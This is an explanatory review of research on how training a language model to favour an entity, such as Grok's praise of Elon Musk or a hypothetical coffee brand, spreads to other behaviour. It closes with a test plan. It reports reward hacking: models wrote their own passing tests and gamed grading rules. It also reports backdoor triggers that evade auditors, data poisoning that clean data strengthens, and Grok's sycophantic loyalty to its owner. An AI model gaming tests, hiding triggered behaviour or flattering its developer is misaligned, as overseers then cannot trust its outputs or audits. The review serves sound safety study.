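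If a model keeps a general bonus for an entity, it must represent that bonus somewhere, and sentiment is one of the easier things to find in a model's internal activity. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a single direction that separates positive from negative text in small GPT-2 and Pythia models. They could locate it using 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. Adding the negative direction made the continuation of a glowing film review steadily more hostile. Removing the direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%.

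Tigges and colleagues found that the models also gathered sentiment at words with none of their own, such as commas and people's names. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a subject at the subject's name, so the name would be a natural place for a bonus. But the sentiment in the Tigges study came from other words in the prompt, and a trained attitude would have to supply it from the weights.

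Treating favour as a single direction is also a simplification. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) looked for a direction running from unpleasant to pleasant emotions in 14 models. The direction matched a behavioural reference closely in all six sizes of Qwen3, less well in some other models, and not detectably in three older small ones. Even in models where the direction was clear, other directions also carried sentiment. A model could therefore favour Tarnbrook in one respect without favouring it in every respect.

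In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose 175 statements on subjects such as abortion, and took the direction along which its internal activity varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.96 with those along a direction for good and bad words, and at 0.995 with those along a direction for true and false claims about the order of the alphabet. The model apparently uses much the same direction when it judges something good as when it judges a claim true.

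Lu and colleagues then pushed the model along the direction while it reasoned about questions with known answers. When they pushed it toward "yes" on whether "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that *i* comes before *h* in the alphabet. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed toward "no" and cited their shared classification when pushed toward "yes". All eight models they tested became more likely to give neat arguments for false conclusions, and larger models were no more resistant.

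Grok's answer about fitness has the same structure, since it pairs a favourable verdict with a definition of fitness, working long weeks, that supports the verdict. If training on praise moves a model along this shared direction whenever Musk's name appears, the model should be more inclined to approve of him and to agree with claims about him. That would include insulting claims, which neither a halo effect nor an admirer's role predicts. Lu and colleagues did not test named people or brands, so the link to Grok is a guess.

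Approval can also affect a model's choices without appearing in any text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used steering to attach a pleasant or unpleasant internal pattern to one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and had the model choose a zone. The hidden pattern predictably influenced the choice even when all the visible text was identical. The effect was nearly absent in a base model and emerged during preference optimization, the same stage at which brand picks changed in Parikh's work. Preference optimization is therefore a good place to look for the point at which a pleasant association with a name starts to determine which name a model picks.

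### Roles, rewards and prompts

Roles spread widely, so the role of an admirer is a plausible explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models to flatter users who asked for medical advice. The probit relationship described in the first section held approximately for these models too, across four subjects outside medicine. However, these models flattered the user, whereas an admirer of Tarnbrook would flatter the company even to a user who disliked it.

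Training a model to adopt a warmer persona can also make it less accurate. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the research, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models this way. The models made more factual errors and affirmed more false beliefs, but their scores on standard benchmarks held up, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the change.

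The trouble with a one-sided reward is that it has no stopping point. If an answer earns one point for each compliment, the best answer always contains another compliment. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the ideal result of such training is

new odds = old odds × e^(reward difference ÷ β)

where the odds compare two possible answers and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model prefers "Musk is fit for his age" to "Musk is fitter than LeBron James" by 1,000 to 1, but the second answer earns 7 points more. With β at 1, the two answers become about equally likely. With β at 0.5, the absurd one wins by about 1,200 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) A developer could therefore turn mild favour into absurdity by changing one setting, without adding any new praise to the training data.

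Ordinary supervised examples work differently because each one shows how much praise to give. A model fits the examples worse if its praise is stronger than theirs.

Human raters reward some flattery. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on people's preferences. People consistently preferred the fine-tuned models, which gave longer answers and scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. That increase is small, and it again concerns flattery of the user. This explanation can account for Grok only if something in xAI's training rewarded praise of Musk in particular, and there is no public evidence of that.

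Words in a prompt can also shift a judgement that should not depend on them. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) asked models to price a necklace that had cost $2.43. The four models that reliably priced photographs gave estimates 1.9 to 3.3 times as high when the wearer was in formal clothes as when the necklace lay flat on its own. When Lee described the settings in words, without a photograph, all six models tested gave a price at least twice as high for formal dress as for casual clothes in a recycling yard.

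Telling the models to ignore the clothing and setting reliably helped only one, Claude Fable 5, whose formal price fell from 3.3 to 2.6 times its price for the recycling yard. The study used a single necklace and about ten sessions per condition, and the written descriptions differed in more than the clothes. One model priced the necklace highest at a party, so smart dress alone doesn't explain the effect.

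A user who asks whether Musk could beat Mike Tyson supplies similar context, and search results full of praise would supply much more. If pressure alone explained the answers, Grok would favour other people too. Asking it whether Dolly Parton could beat Tyson, ideally with search off, would have been an easy way to test this.

### Which explanation fits Grok

The degrading contests are the best evidence that Grok followed a rule that Musk wins. Grok ranked him first at drinking urine. If it had only associated Musk with good qualities, it should have ranked him last, and if it had been acting as his admirer, it should have objected. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because "best at" can make almost anything sound like an achievement, and the users clearly wanted Musk to win.

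Grok chose Ohtani over Musk to bat, and the private assistant preferred James's physique, which is evidence against a fixed rule of favouring Musk. A halo allows for such exceptions. If Musk had a 73% chance in each of ten independent contests, he would win all ten only about 4% of the time. But a halo does not explain the choice of Ohtani well, because a bonus large enough to put Musk ahead of other star athletes should usually have put him ahead of Ohtani too.

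Grok tends to concede the obvious point and then change the criterion, which is more like an admirer's behaviour than a halo effect. A halo effect would raise Grok's rating of Musk's athletic ability, whereas an admirer can admit that James is the better athlete and then argue that athletics isn't what matters. Changing the criterion also takes much less favour. Suppose Musk trails James by 8 on athletic ability and leads him by 1 on stamina at work. A bonus of 4 gives Musk a 2% chance of winning on athletic ability and a 99% chance on stamina.

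The choice to wipe out Slovakia rather than disable Musk's brain supports the same conclusion, although it comes from a single exchange. If the model had simply learned to name Musk whenever he was one of two options, it would have chosen to disable his brain. Instead it protected him, as a loyal admirer would.

Grok's tone changed quickly, which is evidence against a rule fixed in its weights, unless a new instruction was masking the rule. But pressure from users' prompts alone can hardly explain why two Grok models later preferred Musk to Gandhi in CivAI's demo. It seems most likely that the newer models had some loyalty to Musk in their weights or hidden instructions, and that the prompts on X drew out its most ridiculous forms. How any such loyalty got there is unknown.

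### Why most trained attitudes stay modest

Training an attitude does not normally produce superlatives. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic has found that efforts to shape the character of its model, Claude, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, even though Anthropic wanted those traits to spread. This is a useful corrective to the more dramatic experiments. Similarly, when Yan and colleagues trained negativity about Biden, it barely spread to Kamala Harris, and their deliberately subtle slanted examples did not lead the model to call Biden the worst president in history in every respect.

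An explanation of superlatives therefore has to account for the cases where they don't appear. If a halo formed whenever a model learned to like something, superlatives would be more common than they are. A one-sided reward is a better explanation, because it would produce superlatives only when a developer happened to use that kind of reward. Over-ripple errors in edited facts are mistakes about the subject of a question, so they explain little about how extreme the praise is.

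No known study has isolated the cause of these superlatives, but an experiment to do so would be fairly cheap with an open model. Researchers could train one copy to pick Tarnbrook in close contests with other coffee brands and another to pick an equally obscure tea brand. They could then ask both copies about contests in which Tarnbrook trails by increasing amounts, measured by the untrained model's log-odds. A halo is the likelier cause if Tarnbrook's advantage over the tea-trained copy's answers shrinks as the gap grows. A winning rule is likelier if the first copy keeps picking Tarnbrook about 98% of the time. Researchers could also ask both copies which company has the most rats in its warehouse, since only the rule should put Tarnbrook first.

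Testing the reward's role would require training two more copies of the model to praise Tarnbrook, both by reinforcement learning. One would earn points for every compliment, and the other only for the first two. If only the first copy declared Tarnbrook the greatest company in history, the lack of a limit on rewarded compliments would be the cause.

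## Predicting and limiting the spread

A developer about to train a model to praise Tarnbrook's coffee would like to know where else the praise will turn up. Even experts are bad at predicting this from reading the training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour on some other subject. Many of these datasets read like ordinary training data. For example, training on one set of everyday questions makes a model apologise repeatedly when a user criticises it.

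For each of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers tried to pick, from a list of eight behaviours, one that the dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets cause several of the behaviours. If only the behaviour that the search for each dataset was aiming for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57% and random guessing 12.5%. The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to guess, so people would probably do better on ordinary data.

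### Forecasts from inside the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. They run the training data through the untrained model and average its internal activity at the end of each example. They then add this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions:

activity while answering = usual activity + α × average activity on the training data

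The number α sets the strength of the addition. If the addition makes the model name Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader more often, the method predicts that training will do the same. On one model, the method took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of training.

Each dataset favours an entity without naming it, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything wrong with the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the entity when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

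| Entity | Untrained | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right for three of the four, but it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and was wrong about New York. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and kept the best result, which may have made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

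A control helps explain the New York result. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference cut the city's share to 0.8%, so both kinds of fine-tuning lowered it. The slanted data raised the share by 2.6 points relative to that control. The forecast did not account for the general effect of fine-tuning, which was much larger than the effect of the slant.

For edited facts, gradient similarity helped predict which answers would change. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tests a related measure on ordinary fine-tuning. The measure is how far the first training step would push the model toward a harmful answer on each of a set of unrelated prompts. It correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change Nadaf later measured, even after 375 steps.

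The measure succeeds mostly by identifying prompts whose answers change easily under any training. A first training step on harmless chat data pointed slightly more toward harmful answers than a first step on insecure code did. A developer could therefore use the measure to choose which questions about Tarnbrook to watch, but it is much less useful for judging whether a dataset is safe.

### Distance from the default persona

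Zhao and colleagues' Persona Hierarchy Model predicts whether a habit learned under one system prompt will appear under others. In this account, every character a language model plays is a shared default persona with its own features added. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes the shared persona, so the habit spreads. Training under a more unusual prompt mostly changes the features specific to that character.

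To test this, Zhao and colleagues compared two measures. One is narrowness, their name for the difference described in the first section between a behaviour's rate under the training prompt and its average rate under other prompts. The other is the prompt's distance from the default. To measure it, they had the untrained model read 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged its internal activity, and compared the averages:

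distance from default = 1 − cosine of the angle between the prompt's average and the default average

They took the mean of this distance over a band of middle layers. They then trained two models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, under 15 system prompts each, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. In other words, distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in the first model and a third in the second. (The paper's abstract has "similarity" where its results show distance.)

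They also deliberately reduced the distance of a "playful mentor" prompt, from 0.0221 to 0.0014, by training Qwen3-4B to respond to web texts under that prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they then trained the model to cheat under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step. The same treatment reduced the narrowness of goblin mentions only from 61.9 to 51.3, so distance is clearly not the only factor.

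Earlier training can also undo the confinement. Goblin training under an unusual prompt normally gave a narrowness of 63.5, but only 4.8 if the model had already learned the habit with no system prompt. A developer who trains in stages would have to measure the distances again before each stage.

The theory predicts that a model trained to praise Tarnbrook under "You are a helpful assistant" will praise it under more system prompts than a model trained to do so in the role of an eccentric barista. It doesn't predict what either model will say about Tarnbrook's labour record or a rival's coffee, because the experiments varied the system prompt but not the entity.

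Persona vectors have a similar gap. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to build one. A model answers questions while a prompt tells it to show the trait, and again while a prompt tells it to show the opposite. A second model discards the answers that fail to do so. Then

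persona vector = average activity on answers with the trait − average activity on answers with its opposite

Developers can use the vector to score training data before training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score measures how far the activity on a training example differs from the original model's along the vector. An example with a high score is likely to shift the model's character, and scoring can catch examples that pass an ordinary content filter.

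A developer could try to use fawning and hostile answers about Tarnbrook to build a vector for admiring the company. That vector would presumably also contain much general approval. Subtracting a vector built the same way for a rival might leave the part specific to Tarnbrook, but these studies did not test this.

The probit line from the first section gives a more practical forecast. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it on four models, then used it to predict the fifth model's behaviour outside the trained subject from its behaviour on that subject. The predictions accounted for a median of 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. A developer could train a few weak copies on Tarnbrook's taste, measure how they rate Tarnbrook as an employer, and extend the line to predict the full-strength model's rating. It is unknown whether attitudes toward a brand follow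 such a line.

Gentler training is a poor remedy because it reduces the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour the developer wanted. Changing the size of the LoRA add-on, or a common penalty on large weights, altered the line's slope by at most 0.13. Training only the model's last three layers did lower the slope for unsafe advice. From medical to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

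### Holding the default persona still

Zhao and colleagues turn their theory into a remedy called persona-preserving regularization. While the model learns a habit under one system prompt, a penalty discourages any change in its answers under the default prompt:

loss = usual training loss + weight × gap between the original and current models under the default prompt

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. A simpler version, replay, mixes the original model's answers under the default prompt into the training data, and it worked about as well.

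The table shows how often each habit appeared after training under "You are a helpful assistant". The first figure in each cell is for that prompt and the second is the average for other prompts.

| Habit and model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins, Qwen3-4B | 56% / 39% | 61% / 5% |
| Goblins, Llama-3.1-8B | 60% / 51% | 64% / 6% |
| Cheating, Qwen3-4B | 69% / 70% | 74% / 11% |
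| Cheating, Llama-3.1-8B | 88% / 87% | 87% / 25% |

The penalty also reduced cheating on prompts it had never covered, which is what the theory predicts if the model uses its default persona to answer all of them. However, a quarter of Llama's answers still involved cheating.

The penalty worked even better in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it write its own passing test. Without the penalty, the model exploited the loophole in 42% to 55% of its answers under four prompts, one of which told it not to. The penalty cut this rate to at most 0.2%, and accuracy was between 43% and 45% with or without it. A standard penalty on changes under the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but it eliminated most of the improvement in accuracy.

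Here the cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, so the penalty prevented it from developing. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a model in reinforcement learning must first produce a trick by chance before the reward can strengthen it. In supervised training, the examples demonstrate the trick directly.

A retailer could use the method only if it wanted the praise under a special prompt, such as the one for its shop. If it wanted the default assistant to recommend Tarnbrook, the penalty would oppose the training. The method also limits spread only between prompts, not between subjects, so the assistant could still call Tarnbrook a wonderful employer under the shop's prompt. A developer might add a second penalty on wage questions asked under the shop's prompt, but that is untested.

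A well-confined behaviour is also harder to find. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama to give risky financial advice under a system prompt containing a trigger, such as a certain date. When the trigger was present, about 60% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, whether or not the penalty was used. When the trigger was absent, the penalty cut the rate from 28–49% to 2–5%. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could easily pass the model trained with the penalty.

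### Contrast examples and how they can backfire

A contrast example resembles a training example but concerns a different entity or attribute, and it shows the model which answers should stay the same. To confine praise to Tarnbrook's taste, a developer could add questions about its wages and delivery vans, paired with the answers the model gave before this training. In Yan's experiment, negativity about Joe Biden hardly spread to Kamala Harris, probably because the ordinary data that made up 99% of the training data had a similar effect.

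Clean data can also make a hidden behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to speak only German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. That copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English.

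Training for as many steps on the original 5,000 lists produced no German, so the extra training steps were not the cause. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the German disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

The effect also appears when the training answers are less cryptic. A model trained on 600 requests from Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name, took on a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, raised that rate to 72%.

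Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the first dataset, Michael's name and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the model can attribute the German to either. It attributes it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the task is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. If L is the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present, then

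L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values Clarke and colleagues chose (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

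The experiments support that last point, since replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German. But good contrast examples are closely matched by design, so they are the most likely to cause the problem.

Suppose a retailer buys 5,000 product descriptions that all mention Tarnbrook coffee and slightly favor it. A model trained on these alone might seem neutral in every test. As a precaution, the retailer adds thousands of even-handed descriptions of other coffees, but training on them ties the preference more firmly to Tarnbrook's name. If the regression is right, contrast examples should vary the feature to which the developer wants to limit the preference. To limit it to taste, the examples should still name Tarnbrook but describe its other attributes neutrally.

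Applying Clarke and colleagues' findings to brands is an extrapolation, because they tied traits to a user's name and did not test favour toward a brand. They used two small language models, an image classifier and data made for the purpose. In other studies, the poisoned data usually worked on its own, and clean data weakened or confined the trait without strengthening it. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned data hardly worked on its own, so a dataset that seems safe when tested alone can evidently still cause problems when mixed with other data.

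### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which Dubiński and colleagues tried on the Hitler persona, means requesting the unwanted trait during training and dropping the request afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

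Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads the model to expect Spanish, so it has little to learn from seeing it and training doesn't change its general habits. The method can also limit the side effects of training on odd tastes. Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular preferences, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, made some of its unrelated answers malicious. Adding a prompt during training that described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the malicious answers, and the model kept the odd tastes.

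For Tarnbrook, the training prompt might read "You admire everything about Tarnbrook, including how it treats its staff". Ideally, once the prompt is removed, the assistant would still praise the taste, as the training examples do, but would no longer admire Tarnbrook in general.

Telling a model during training that it has an unwanted attitude protects against that attitude only if the wording is exact. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to stop a model from picking up another model's love of one animal. Telling the model that it loved animals in general failed, and so did telling it that it loved a fictional character of that species. By analogy, "You love coffee companies" would probably not protect against a fondness for Tarnbrook. The developer therefore has to know the unwanted attitude in advance, which is hard when the attitude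 is accidental.

The prompt also has to elicit the trait it is meant to suppress. Earlier work found that prompts that elicit a trait more strongly also suppress it better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to produce any, perhaps because the model refused. Praise for a coffee company should be easier to elicit.

In Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment, inoculation was much less effective than their penalty. The model still cheated in 23% to 45% of its answers, and under two of the four prompts it was less accurate than before training.

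Even when inoculation works, restoring the training prompt can bring the trait back in full, as happened with the Hitler persona. Less obvious prompts can also bring it back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that best revive a suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted revival better than similarity of wording or meaning, so a tester can't find all the risky prompts by paraphrasing the training prompt.

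Contrast examples can make the problem worse. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that game a grading rule, with an "inoculation prompt" that asked for such answers. Under this prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the training examples with honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

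*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes varying the prompts used with the clean examples by including neutral prompts, unrelated statements, and negations of the inoculation prompt. This is meant to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait, though the exact training prompt still triggers it.

### Supplying or removing a direction

Preventative steering works like inoculation but uses a persona vector instead of words. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and stops adding it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the training examples no longer push the model toward it.

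Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using training answers that were both malicious and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn to write in capitals without becoming malicious. A second model scored malice from 0 to 100.

| Training | Malice score | Answers in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation, three prompts in rotation | 31.5 | 54.8% |
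| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Both methods removed more than half of the malice and almost half of the harmless habit of writing in capital letters. Stronger settings stopped nearly all the malice but also stopped the capitals. A retailer might similarly find that protecting against general admiration for Tarnbrook weakens the praise for its taste, which is much closer to admiration than capital letters are to malice.

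Steering worked better than rotating prompts on a model that was already malicious. After further training on malicious data, the model's score was 61 points lower with steering than without it, while rotating prompts changed the score by less than one point. Steering may therefore suit a developer who discovers an attitude late, as OpenAI did with its goblins.

Nadaf removes the trait's directions altogether. The method finds a few directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one, and deletes that component from the model's activity at every step of training:

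new activity = activity − its component along the chosen directions

Nadaf applied this method to a model learning to give bad advice. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model's score for the behaviour it was supposed to learn also fell, from 0.902 to 0. That behaviour was giving reckless advice, so a method that removes recklessness could hardly have preserved it. Praise for Tarnbrook's coffee may also depend on general approval. If so, deleting approval would remove the praise too.

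Timing matters a great deal. Deleting the directions from the model's activity after training removed only about a third of its misalignment, and three attempts to edit the trait out of the finished weights failed. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates during training, while leaving the activity alone, had no effect. Null-space methods for editing facts also restrict weight changes, but they do so to protect outputs for chosen names.

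A milder alternative is to penalise a feature only when training strengthens it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and applies a penalty only when chosen internal features move further in the harmful direction. Misalignment can still return if training goes on long enough, presumably through internal changes that the chosen features do not capture.

### A test plan for Tarnbrook

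None of these methods has a track record with brands, so a developer would have to test the result. Suppose a retailer wants its assistant to praise the taste of Tarnbrook coffee without changing its other behavior. The developer first invents a matched rival, Marrowby, and gives both companies the same one-line description wherever a question needs one. Before this training, the model has read nothing about either company, so any lasting difference in how it treats them should come from the training.

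The developer then trains copies of one original model, using the same number of examples, answer lengths and training steps throughout:

- Tarnbrook copies learn 1,000 exchanges that praise the taste of its coffee.
- Marrowby copies learn the same exchanges with the name changed, in case one name simply sounds more appealing.
- Opinion-only copies learn 1,000 equally enthusiastic answers about jigsaw puzzles, colours and walking routes, with no brands or drinks.

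Each kind should have at least three copies, because training runs vary. The opinion-only copies show the effect of learning to voice opinions, which was the main confound in Terry's experiment with sports teams. They also show general effects of fine-tuning, like the one that made Qwen3-14B less favorable toward New York.

Before training, the developer writes down how much change is acceptable. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, offer a usable format. They wanted models that accept more false claims when the claims have a certain style, without becoming less accurate overall. They accept a training set-up only if

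change on target ≥ δ and size of the change elsewhere ≤ ε

The user chooses both δ and ε. For Tarnbrook, δ might be 40 points and ε 5 points, with a stricter limit of 1 point for stories that mention the brand unprompted. Choosing the limits after seeing the results would make it too easy to decide that whatever happened was acceptable.

The limits determine how many answers the test needs. With 200 answers from each kind of model, the margin of error on a difference is up to about 10 points, which is too wide to check a limit of 5 points. With about 2,100 answers from each, it falls to 3 points. The answers should come from many different questions, since repeated answers to one question add little information. A result passes only if the full range, the measured difference plus or minus its margin of error, lies within the limit.

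The results below are invented. For the negative superlatives, the model must choose between the two companies, such as which has more rats in its warehouse, and the figures show how often it picks Tarnbrook. The last row counts stories that mention Tarnbrook, and the remaining rows count favourable answers.

| Test | Untrained | Opinion-only | Tarnbrook copies | Difference from opinion-only | Limit | Result |
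|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste of Tarnbrook | 20% | 35% | 90% | +55 | at least 40 | Pass |
| Taste of Marrowby | 20% | 35% | 36% | +1 | 5 either way | Pass |
| Tarnbrook as an employer | 30% | 50% | 65% | +15 | 5 either way | Fail |
| Negative superlatives | 50% | 50% | 71% | +21 | 5 either way | Fail |
| Stories, no brand in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 2% | +2 | 1 | Fail |

The praise has spread to Tarnbrook's conduct as an employer, with a spread ratio of 15 ÷ 55, or about 0.27. The ratio would have been 0.50 if measured against the untrained model. The praise has not spread to the rival, so the model hasn't simply become more favorable toward coffee companies in general.

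The negative superlatives point to a different fault, a partly learned winning rule, since a halo would have lowered that figure.

The developer should also repeat the tests under conditions that could act as triggers, including the shop's system prompt, the exact format of the training examples, and subjects common in those examples, such as breakfast. If the training used an inoculation prompt, the tests should include that prompt and others that put the model in a similar internal state.

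To fix the employer result, the developer could add neutral exchanges about Tarnbrook's wages and working hours, which keep the name but change the attribute. To fix the superlatives, it should add comparisons that Tarnbrook loses. Documents that give a reason for the praise, such as the quality of the beans, might also help, though a few contrary examples can outweigh them. After retraining, the developer should rerun every test, including those the model passed, because the new examples may have created a trigger. It should keep the same limits but use new questions, since the model may have learned the answers to the old ones.
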